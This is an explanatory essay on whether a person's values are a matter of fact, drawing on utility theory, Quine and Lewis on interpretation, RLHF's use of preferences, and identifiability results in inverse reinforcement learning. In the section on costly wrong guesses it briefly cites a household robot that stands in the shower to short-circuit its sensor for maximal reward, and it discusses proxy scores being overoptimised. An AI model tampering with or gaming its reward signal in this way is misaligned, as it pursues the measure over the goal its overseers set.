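# Whether Human Values Have a Referent or Are Created by the Procedure That Synthesises Them

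## What it would mean for a person's values to be a matter of fact

A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose, and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers would like to write one down for a person so that a machine could act on what that person values. Nobody can observe such a function directly, so anyone who wants one has to start from evidence, such as what the person buys or says or what happens in her brain, and decide how to interpret it. The words "what this person values" may refer to something that exists before anyone chooses how to measure or define it. If so, that thing is the referent of those words, and a utility function can match it or fail to. If not, the choices made in constructing the function determine what counts as the person's values.

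Suppose a smoker named Ana says she wants to quit, buys cigarettes most days, and has never considered a pill that would remove the craving. Smokers typically say they want to quit but keep buying cigarettes. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed a 2022 national survey of US adults and found that 67.7% of smokers wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. They warn that people may give survey answers that sound acceptable, so even Ana's statement that she wants to quit is evidence that someone has to interpret.

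Suppose Ana says she values her health more than smoking but keeps buying cigarettes. Whether what she says is true depends partly on what a preference is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a long dispute on this point. Many economists treat a preference as a pattern in actual or possible choices, which makes Ana's claim look false, at least on most days. Mentalists treat it as a state of mind, which Ana could really have even if a craving stops her from acting on it. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in evaluating options and motivating action. Ana's case is difficult for them because what she endorses when she evaluates her options is not what moves her to buy cigarettes.

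### Three answers

A utility function *u* represents Ana's preferences if *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. Any other function that keeps the same order does this equally well. To capture how strongly she prefers things, theorists since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have used gambles. Suppose Ana would rather be healthy without cigarettes than go on as she is, and would rather go on as she is than have lung disease. The best of these outcomes is assigned 1 and the worst 0. If she finds her present life exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst, her present life gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a temperature scale, so "the one correct utility function" always means unique except for the choice of scale.

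The construction also requires Ana's preferences to be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. The pill makes completeness a problem, because Ana has never compared a life with the pill to anything else.

According to the determinate view, one utility function is correct for Ana before anyone tries to work it out. She already ranks the pill somewhere, though she has never thought about it, and craving or ignorance may hide the ranking from her and everyone else. If two researchers disagree about her values, at least one of them is wrong, just as when two doctors disagree about her blood pressure. The view fits the common experience of finding out, after chasing something for years, that one never much wanted it.

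On the partly determinate view, the facts about Ana rule out a great many utility functions but leave more than one. A function on which she longs for lung disease is wrong about her. But one function may rank quitting first, while another gives the pleasure of a cigarette enough weight to rank smoking first. If both fit everything true of Ana and rest on defensible choices, both are admissible utility functions. A natural rule is then to call the sentence about her health true if every admissible function ranks health higher, false if none does, and neither if they split. This idea has a precedent in decision theory, where Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that under fairly wide conditions one can recover an incomplete preference ordering from the whole set of utility functions that respect it, though not from any single one.

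On the construction view, nothing settles how Ana ranks health and smoking until someone chooses a procedure. Her habits, cravings and opinions are real, but they do not amount to a ranking on their own. A procedure such as Stuart Armstrong's proposal for combining a person's partial preferences would create her ranking, whereas on the other two views it would estimate one. Kanwal and Tran (2026) come close to the construction view in *Constructive Alignment*, where they argue that people form preferences through interaction and that asking about a preference already intervenes in it. Their claim is mostly psychological, though. Someone could agree that a conversation about the pill gave Ana her opinion of it and still hold that she has that opinion afterwards and that a utility function could get it wrong.

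Construction and partial determinacy differ in the kind of mistake each allows. If the facts constrain the answer at all, researchers can carry out a procedure perfectly and still be wrong about Ana. If the facts don't constrain it, she can complain that the researchers had the wrong receipts or broke their own rules, but the result can't misdescribe her in any other way. The distinction may be less clear in practice. If the admissible set has only one member (apart from scale), partial determinacy becomes the determinate view, and if the set includes the output of every procedure anyone might propose, partial determinacy would be hard to tell from construction. So a good part of the disagreement is about how large the set is.

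### Missing evidence and missing facts

Suppose Ana's bank statements show that she bought twenty packs of cigarettes in March. The statements are consistent with her having smoked them all, and also with her having given five to her brother. This is underdetermination, where the available evidence fits several answers but one of them may still be true. In this case one of them is true, and her brother could tell us which.

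Even a complete film of Ana's life would not show on which day she became a heavy smoker, because the phrase "heavy smoker" is too vague to pick out a particular day. This is indeterminacy, where several answers fit all the facts and none of them is the only true one. A clinic can decide that twenty cigarettes a day counts as heavy, and the rule may be sensible, but the clinic would be deciding how to use a word without learning anything new about Ana.

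The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the best-known claim of indeterminacy. He argued that a speaker's sentences always allow alternative translations and that, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, "nothing objective in the world can decide" which one is right. In his view, more data would not settle the question, because there is no fact about which translation is right. Working out someone's values from her conduct is a little like translating her, which is one reason people suspect that values are indeterminate too.

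The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps in a person's preference ranking by whether and how the person can fill them. Some gaps have exactly one resolution. These usually arise because the person has not yet reflected or lacks some information, and the underlying ranking is complete. Other gaps have several resolutions, and it is "genuinely undetermined" which one the person will reach. A few have none. For example, someone may be unable to say, even after more thought, whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

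Ana's silence about the pill could be a gap with one resolution or several, and these look alike from the outside. Asking her may not tell them apart either, because if she says "yes, I'd take it", she may be reporting a preference she already had or forming one on the spot.

Much of the dispute over values depends on the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy, which is easy to overlook. If no observation could decide between two accounts of Ana, it does not follow that neither is the true one. That conclusion requires a further premise, for example that her values consist only of what an observer could see. A defender of the determinate view can therefore accept any amount of underdetermination. The partly determinate view requires some real indeterminacy, and construction requires a great deal of it.

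A meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how to weigh them, does not settle Ana's case. Ana wishes she did not want cigarettes, which seems to favour health. But the wish is one more fact about her, and somebody still has to say how much it counts against her daily purchases. A different smoker might wish that he worried less about his lungs, and few people would conclude from this that he does not value them.

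The gap between a utility function and its target matters more when something powerful acts on the function. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking a goal once the measure itself is optimised. If an app rewards Ana for every day without a cigarette purchase on her card, she may smoke less at first and later learn to pay cash. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites machine learning experiments with the same pattern, in which stronger optimisation of a stand-in score first improved and then reduced performance on the standard it stood in for. The law as stated assumes a goal that is separate from the measure. Which of the three views is right or nearly right determines whether Ana's values can be such a goal, and whether any definition of them could be what the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a true name, a definition that holds up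 under strong optimisation.

### Moral truths and truths about Ana

People often confuse the question about Ana with the much older question of whether there are moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* defines moral anti-realism as the denial that moral properties exist independently of minds. "Ana ought to quit" might be a moral claim, but "Ana values her health more than smoking" describes her, and it could be true of someone whose values are terrible.

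Whether moral facts exist and whether a person has definite values seem to be separate questions. A moral realist may think cruelty is wrong whatever anybody wants, and still think that Ana has no definite ranking of health and cigarettes. An anti-realist may think that she has one, since a ranking that depends on her mind can still be a matter of fact, just as her headache is. Even if there are moral truths, their existence would not show a researcher how to find them in a record of Ana's purchases. *The Specification Trap* (2025) grants for the sake of argument that objective moral facts exist, and observes that the problem for AI is then estimation rather than specification, still with no method for inferring the right values from behaviour. The same distinction applies to Ana's own values. A researcher estimates her utility function on the determinate view and specifies it on the construction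 view.

John Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, draws a related distinction between a person's values, which are roughly what she yearns for when she imagines it, and goodness, which is whatever people tell one another they should value. A reader asked him about a sadist brought up to believe that torturing animals is wrong. Wentworth replied that if nearly all humans enjoyed such torture, they should, by their own values, do a lot of it. He thought people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be the universally right ones. His distinction is not quite the philosophers', because his "goodness" is a social product and not the moral truth that realists have in mind. Another reader objected that he counts helping sick friends among his values, though shopping for one feels merely annoying. Ana may well endorse her wish to quit without yearning for it,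 in which case it might not count as one of her values on Wentworth's test.

### Why designers of AI came to ask

Language models learn much of how to respond from comparisons. A person, or increasingly another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the language model towards the kind of answer that wins. Researchers call the wider aim value alignment, and this method uses the comparisons as its target. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, whose human judges had to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Training reduced their verdicts to a single score that didn't distinguish deep moral commitments from passing tastes. If Ana were a judge, her preference for a cheerful answer about where to buy cigarettes would count towards the same score as her wish to quit.

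Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, checked how common this is. They started from four heavily cited papers on training with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that were actually about value alignment. Of these, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% used principles instead. About 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

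These figures need some care because all four starting papers are about training models on human feedback, so a sample of papers that cite them was bound to lean towards preferences. The sample also stops at 2024, and the annotators agreed more often about whether a paper relied on preferences (about 85% of the time) than about whether it defined values at all (75%). The survey is good evidence about one influential line of work, but it does not show that preferences are a bad substitute for values, because that would require some account of what values are.

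Some of the surveyed researchers acknowledged the gap. The InstructGPT paper, as Smart and colleagues quote it, says that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in any broader sense. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues deliberately set the matter aside, assuming that one can align a very capable AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving human values.

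Großmann argues that human values "do not define a unique, static alignment target". He treats choosing a target, finding out what people in fact want, and dealing with a moving target as separate problems. His reasons are mostly that people differ, that they conflict, and that they change, partly under the influence of AI itself. All of that could be true even if Ana has perfectly definite values this afternoon. Trying to find out what she in fact wants even seems to assume that she does.

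The 2025 post *Don't use the phrase "human values"* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, argued that the phrase blurs what people prefer with what is morally good. It also objected that the phrase leaves unclear which humans it covers and whether it means those people as they are or as they would be after reflection. The phrase can also carry a hidden assumption, for instance that everyone would come to value the same things given enough time and information. The post recommended saying "preferences" and specifying whose, or saying "moral goodness" if that is the subject.

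Wentworth answered that the vagueness of "values" was useful to him in two ways. Newcomers like to argue about which values a machine should have, he wrote, when the harder problem is to point a mind reliably at anything at all, and a noncommittal word keeps the discussion on that problem. He also wanted a placeholder for something in people that he could not yet define, and that is not preference, utility, morality or goals. A reply objected that readers would not guess this intention and proposed "alignment target" for the first use. Another commenter doubted that "preferences" was any clearer, because a man who wants to go to the shop wants the food he believes it sells, and it is not obvious which of these is the preference.

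The second use is the one relevant to Ana. A placeholder works if there turns out to be something to replace it with, and Wentworth had conceded in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that nobody really knows whether human values are "A Thing at all". The advice to speak of the preferences a person would have after reflection has a similar problem, because it assumes that reflection would lead Ana to one set of preferences rather than several.

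## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone values

A researcher can try to infer Ana's values from what she does, instead of from what she says or would say after reflection. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this idea to 1964, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the objective it optimises. In the 1970s, economists took up similar questions about people. Machine learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and learns behaviour that collects a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

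Most methods of this kind assume that a person picks the best action available, perhaps with some random mistakes. That assumption is wrong for Ana if she regularly gives in to craving. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that when nobody knows how rational a person is, her behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

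### One behaviour, two unknowns

A policy π lists what a person does in every situation she could face. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy, so all of a person's good sense and biases are part of the planner. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that someone with those rewards and that way of planning would behave exactly as the person does.

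Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows a person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Such an observer can already predict everything Ana will do, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The theorem also says that if a planner can produce π, then some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore rules out the planners that could never produce it, but no reward functions.

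One evening Ana has a craving, and a friend offers her a cigarette, which she can smoke or decline. She smokes it, and at least four explanations fit her choice.

| How Ana plans | *R*(smoke) | *R*(decline) | What she does | Better action according to *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | smokes | smoke |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | smokes | decline |
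| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | smokes | neither |
| Craving: adds 1.5 to smoking, then takes the higher total | 0 | 1 | smokes | decline |

In the last row, smoking scores 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 and declining scores 1, so Ana smokes although her reward function favours declining. Under this planner, her choice still depends on what she values. If *R*(smoke) were −1, smoking would score 0.5 and she would decline.

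Ana's friends would probably choose the craving explanation, and nobody would choose the anti-greedy one. But the act fits all four explanations. A machine trying to help her would keep her supplied with cigarettes if it used the greedy explanation, but would help her quit if it used the craving explanation.

Observing Ana in a second situation would not settle the matter. She might decline on days when a nicotine patch has taken the craving away, as the craving explanation predicts. The greedy explanation can fit this too, because a reward function may assign different numbers in different situations. Maybe she likes smoking only when she has a craving, just as people like food more when they are hungry. Theorem 1 covers any number of situations, so when a new observation rules out one pair, there are always others with the same reward function and a different planner.

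The same gap appears if the observer reasons with probabilities. To say how likely Ana's behaviour would be if *R* were her reward function, the observer has to average over the ways she might plan:

P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*), summed over all planners *p*.

The formula cannot be evaluated until someone supplies P(*p*), the probability of each planner before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further assumption. Here, "ought" refers only to what Ana should do according to her own reward function.

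### How costly a wrong guess can be

Being unable to identify *R* matters because the candidates can recommend very different things. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward readings may be false. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of error is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. Ana's behaviour may likewise be a distorted report of her reward function.

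The regret of a policy σ under a reward function *R* is the difference between the highest total reward anyone could expect under *R* and the total that σ can expect. Let σ be the policy of a machine that acts on Ana's behalf. Then, whichever σ the machine follows,

max over *R* of Reg(σ, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and *R* of Reg(σ′, *R*).

For some reward function, the machine's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

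The proof reverses every reward, so if σ earns a total of 5 under *R*, it earns −5 under −*R*. When the regrets of σ under *R* and −*R* are added, its earnings cancel, leaving the gap between the best and worst possible totals under *R*. Two numbers cannot both be less than half of their sum, so σ has a regret of at least half that gap under at least one of *R* and −*R*. Choosing the *R* with the widest gap gives the bound.

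In Ana's case, suppose the machine decides whether she smokes. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs if she smokes although smoking is worth −1 to her and declining is worth 1. A machine that always lets her smoke risks this regret, but one that always stops her does too, since smoking might be worth 1 and declining −1. Tossing a coin keeps the expected regret to at most 1. So if all reward functions remain possible and the machine is judged only by its worst case, it should ignore its observations and toss a coin.

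This is a worst case, not a forecast. Armstrong and Mindermann write of "near-maximal" regret in their introduction, which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. The bound also depends on keeping every reward function as a candidate. Anyone who thinks the anti-greedy explanation is very unlikely can expect much lower regret, but Ana's behaviour doesn't give them a reason to think so.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

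Scientists have a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data. They deal with it partly by preferring simple theories. Someone could therefore accept Theorem 1 and propose choosing the simplest pair that fits Ana's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reply to this proposal in the main part of their argument.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a million random digits have high complexity. The length depends on the programming language *L*, so they write *K*ₗ(*p*, *R*) for the complexity of a pair in that language.

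Three of the explanations in the table generalise to any policy π, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The first combines a planner that always returns π with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second combines the greedy planner with a reward function that assigns 1 to doing what π prescribes and 0 to anything else. The third negates both parts of the second pair. The negated planner −*p* treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*).

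A program can build any of these from any compatible pair in a few small steps, which the paper calls basic operations. It can apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy, then turn the policy into a planner that always returns it or a reward function that rewards following it. It can also attach a zero reward function or a greedy planner, and negate both halves of a pair. Each step takes little code in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if the combinations of steps they need never lengthen the shortest program by more than *c* bits.

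Proposition 7 has a short proof. Suppose the simplest pair that fits Ana's policy has a program *K* bits long. We can extend that program with code that computes her policy from the pair, makes the planner that always returns that policy, and attaches the zero reward function. The result is at most *K* + *c* bits long, so the explanation on which Ana wants nothing is within *c* bits of the simplest explanation. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs, so the right account of Ana can be at most *c* bits shorter than any of the three.

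If (*p*, *R*) fits Ana's behaviour, so does its mirror image (−*p*, −*R*), because −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Building one from the other takes a single basic operation, so their complexities differ by at most *c* (Proposition 8). The mirror image of the craving explanation has *R*(smoke) = 0 and *R*(decline) = −1, with a planner that reverses the rewards before it adds the craving. On this account she values smoking more than declining, yet she would act the same way in every situation. A machine that adopted this explanation would rank everything she cares about in reverse.

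Both propositions are proved, but they depend on the language and on *c*. For any pair, someone can design a language in which the program for that pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Such a language looks contrived, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. The size of *c* matters because a common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits amounts to odds of about a thousand to one. Two pairs of "comparable" complexity could therefore differ a lot in probability, and the propositions do not determine which is more probable.

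One could object that the same argument would discredit simplicity everywhere, but I think physics differs in how its theories are used. A theory of physics stays nearly as simple when two minus signs that cancel out are inserted, and this doesn't trouble physicists.

Two theories that differ only by cancelling signs make the same predictions, and people mostly want theories for their predictions. But a machine that acts for Ana discards the planner and uses *R* alone, so the signs no longer cancel and the sign of *R* affects what the machine does.

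But the objection has some force. A search for the shortest program would still find the right pair if that pair happened to be the shortest. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, Conjecture 9, that a pair people would judge reasonable is well above the minimum complexity. They state it informally and argue for it without a proof. They point out that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

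Part of their case is that a reasonable account of someone contains a lot of detail about her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs require none of this detail, because they describe Ana as either never making a mistake or always making the worst possible one.

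Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that choosing a reasonable account requires information that is not in the policy. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates what someone wants from the mistakes they make.

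These arguments make the conjecture plausible but leave a gap. Ana's policy is very complex, so showing that the reasonable pair is complex does not show that it is more complex than the alternatives. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour first computes what she values and then distorts it with craving and habit. In that case the reasonable pair would be close to the minimum complexity, and the degenerate pairs, which have to contain her policy, might be slightly longer. The failure of the long search for a simple rule is only weak evidence against this, since no general method exists for finding shortest programs. The disagreement between judges is also hard to interpret, since they may disagree either because there is no fact about which of Ana's acts are mistakes or because that fact is hard to discover.

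Switching to another measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count a program's running time, and the account on which Ana wants nothing does just as well on those. To show the same for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, they have to assume that the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because one half of each degenerate pair is almost trivial.

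### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

Researchers knew before 2017 that behaviour does not determine the reward function, even when a person is perfectly rational. A constant reward function, for example, makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two sources of this ambiguity. One is the choice of representation, such as scale, and is harmless. The other is seeing the person in too few environments, and an observer can remove it by watching her act optimally in enough of them. But the ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains however many environments the observer sees, and removing it requires an assumption about the planner.

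A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities that rise exponentially with an action's value. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, and Cao and colleagues analyse a closely related model. Suppose Ana accepts the cigarette on eight evenings out of ten, and let λ measure how random her choices are. In the one-situation example, their model gives

*R*(smoke) − *R*(decline) = λ ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39λ.

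The answer is unique, except that one can add the same constant to both rewards, and it ranks smoking first. The assumption removed the ambiguity by ruling out in advance that Ana regularly smokes against her own values.

Even this assumption is not enough when there is more than one situation. If Ana often goes outside to smoke at work, she may want the cigarette or the company of the colleagues she meets there. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can assign any value to being in each situation and still find exactly one reward function that fits her behaviour. With *n* situations and *k* actions, a reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The probabilities of her actions in each situation must add up to 1, so her behaviour supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves *n* free, one for each situation.

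Much of this freedom is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving, so the best choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) connects the result with earlier work in econometrics, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of situations and actions.

Seeing how someone acts when the consequences of their actions change can remove the remaining ambiguity about what they value. If Ana still went out after her colleagues moved indoors, that would suggest she goes for the cigarette. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or in suitable cases under two different degrees of patience, determines the reward function up to a constant, provided the rewards are the same in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple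 experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which observing two or three people with the same reward function is enough to identify it in this way.

The kind of evidence matters as well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what various kinds of evidence leave open even with unlimited data. Someone who always acts optimally shows which actions are best but not how strongly she prefers them. Comparisons can reveal much more. If Ana compares short stretches of behaviour and makes more mistakes when their values are close, her error rates determine the reward of everything that can happen. If she never made a mistake, she would reveal less, because an observer would see only her ranking.

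These guarantees may not carry over to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards depend on the outcome of an action, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment can be almost arbitrary in another where actions have different effects. The pill could make such a change, since declining a cigarette would no longer lead to an evening of craving. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous in others. Beliefs add further uncertainty, since Ana might smoke partly because she thinks her brand is harmless. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to an agent's beliefs about the world.

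### Allowing for bias

The methods described so far assume that people are more or less rational. An observer who knew exactly how Ana is biased could infer her values more accurately. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a reward function than rational behaviour does, as long as the observer models the irrationality correctly. Wrongly assuming that someone is rational can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour.

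In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a machine could also learn the biases from data, using simulated agents that moved around a grid. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption is not enough, because an agent that perfectly pursues a reward function behaves exactly like one that perfectly avoids its negative. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks.

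Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the inaccuracy of the neural network that stood in for the planner outweighed the gain. The assumptions are also hard to apply to Ana. An observer might learn how she plans from her commute, where she clearly wants to arrive on time, but nicotine may affect her planning in ways that commuting does not. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

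People also learn what they like as they go along. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, the learner's behaviour reveals only which action is best. If the learner's choices instead approach Boltzmann rationality, the observer can estimate all the rewards from how often the learner picks each action, after fixing an arbitrary constant.

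Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied whether an observer can detect a bias. Their simulated user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail, but sometimes misperceives the outcome. Suppose she recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes. An option that really succeeds 20% of the time then seems to her to succeed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 42% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 66% of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world where the true rates are 42% and 66%, so an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she is biased, however long he watches.

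Intervening can help with a different bias, confirmation bias, which leads a user to discount failures of an option she already believes in. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures can distinguish the two with an error rate as low as desired, if the user starts out confident enough. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the test only distinguishes between two models that the researchers specified beforehand, not among all possible planners.

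Each of these results depends partly on an assumption about how people choose. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis relies on the assumed model being right, and that human behaviour rarely fits such models perfectly. Even a wrong model can fit the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard model of noisy choice can fit any policy that gives every action some chance. A further convention then selects a single reward function, which may not be the person's real one if she does not choose as the model assumes.

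### What the theorem does not cover

Theorem 1 is about policies, and a policy leaves out how a person arrives at her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She may want to win his money and rely on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

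If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half. The code would show whether Alice is trying to win or to lose, which her call alone does not, but only if the observer is right about what the variables stand for. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Evidence about Ana's brain could rule out some explanations that fit her behaviour, but someone would still have to decide which processes count as valuing and which as interference.

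Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative, meaning that it concerns what counts as a preference or a mistake and that observation alone cannot supply it. Suppose someone secretly gives Ana a drug that makes her smoke twice as much. On one account, she is still rational and the drug has changed her reward function. On another, her reward function is the same and the drug has taken over her planner. Both accounts fit everything she does, but only the second allows an observer to say that the drug made her act against her values.

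People routinely judge what others value, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Philosophers have proposed constraints on how to interpret a whole person that could serve as these assumptions. Armstrong later tried to get around the limits of behavioural evidence by starting from partial preferences, the comparisons a person makes in her own mental models.

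The theorem shows that Ana's behaviour underdetermines her values, but not that she has no values for such assumptions to be right about. It is compatible with two views. On the determinate view, a normative assumption is a hypothesis about Ana that may be false, even if no record of her purchases could show this. On the construction view, adopting the assumption is part of what gives her a ranking at all.

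## Values as the best interpretation of a whole person

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that nobody can infer Ana's values from her behaviour without assuming something about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. Philosophers of mind had tried to spell out such assumptions decades earlier, because they wanted to know what makes it true that a person believes or wants anything. Some answered that a person has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of her assigns. On this view, Ana values health more than smoking if the interpretation that makes the best sense of her as a whole ranks health higher, even if no such ranking is stored anywhere in her brain.

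*Radical Interpretation*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1974), is one of the most explicit statements of this view. Lewis imagines that we know nothing about the beliefs, desires or language of a man called Karl, but know everything about him as a physical system. We know how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the charge of every particle in him and his whole physical history. We also know which of his states cause which, and what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. These facts go far beyond what a policy contains. An interpreter with the same facts about Ana would know what nicotine does to her brain and what she would do if someone offered her the pill.

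From these facts, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and when each of his sentences is true. Karl's desires come in degrees, on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, so a full solution would contain something close to a utility function.

Lewis is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find all this out. The all-knowing interpreter only makes the question vivid. He presupposes that two physically identical people could not differ in what they want. Wherever the physical facts fail to settle what someone wants, her desires are indeterminate. Any argument from underdetermination to indeterminacy needs a premise of this sort. His is easier to accept than the premise that values consist only of what an observer could see, because it counts everything physical about Ana, including what happens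 inside her.

### Six constraints

Lewis takes his constraints from what everyone already knows about people, for example that they tend to do what they think will get them what they want. He thinks this common-sense theory largely defines the words "belief" and "desire". Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires if it more or less fits the theory. The claim that almost everyone has such a system is empirical, though very safe. Scientific discoveries can't add new constraints, because we would then be talking about something other than beliefs and desires.

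The two constraints that bear most on desire are the Principle of Charity and the Rationalization Principle. Charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing and desiring what the interpreter thinks he ought to. Lewis prefers a version that makes allowances for Karl's history over a cruder one that gives Karl our beliefs and desires. On Lewis's version, some common set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. The match is only rough because upbringing can change basic values too, as when someone learns to like raw eel. If Ana smokes and believes her brand is harmless, the interpreter can still take her to care about her health as much as anyone else does.

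Rationalization requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis puts this in terms of decision theory. Let P(*o* | *a*) be how likely Ana thinks outcome *o* is if she does *a*, and let *u*(*o*) be how much she desires it. Of all the things she could do at a given moment, the one she actually does should have the highest value of

Σ P(*o* | *a*) *u*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

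or at least tie for it.

The other four constraints concern language:

- Truthfulness requires Karl's attitudes to fit a shared practice in which speakers try to say only what is true and expect the same of others.
- Generativity requires a finite and preferably simple set of rules for what his sentences mean.
- Manifestation requires his beliefs to show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason for secrecy or deception.
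- The Triangle Principle requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

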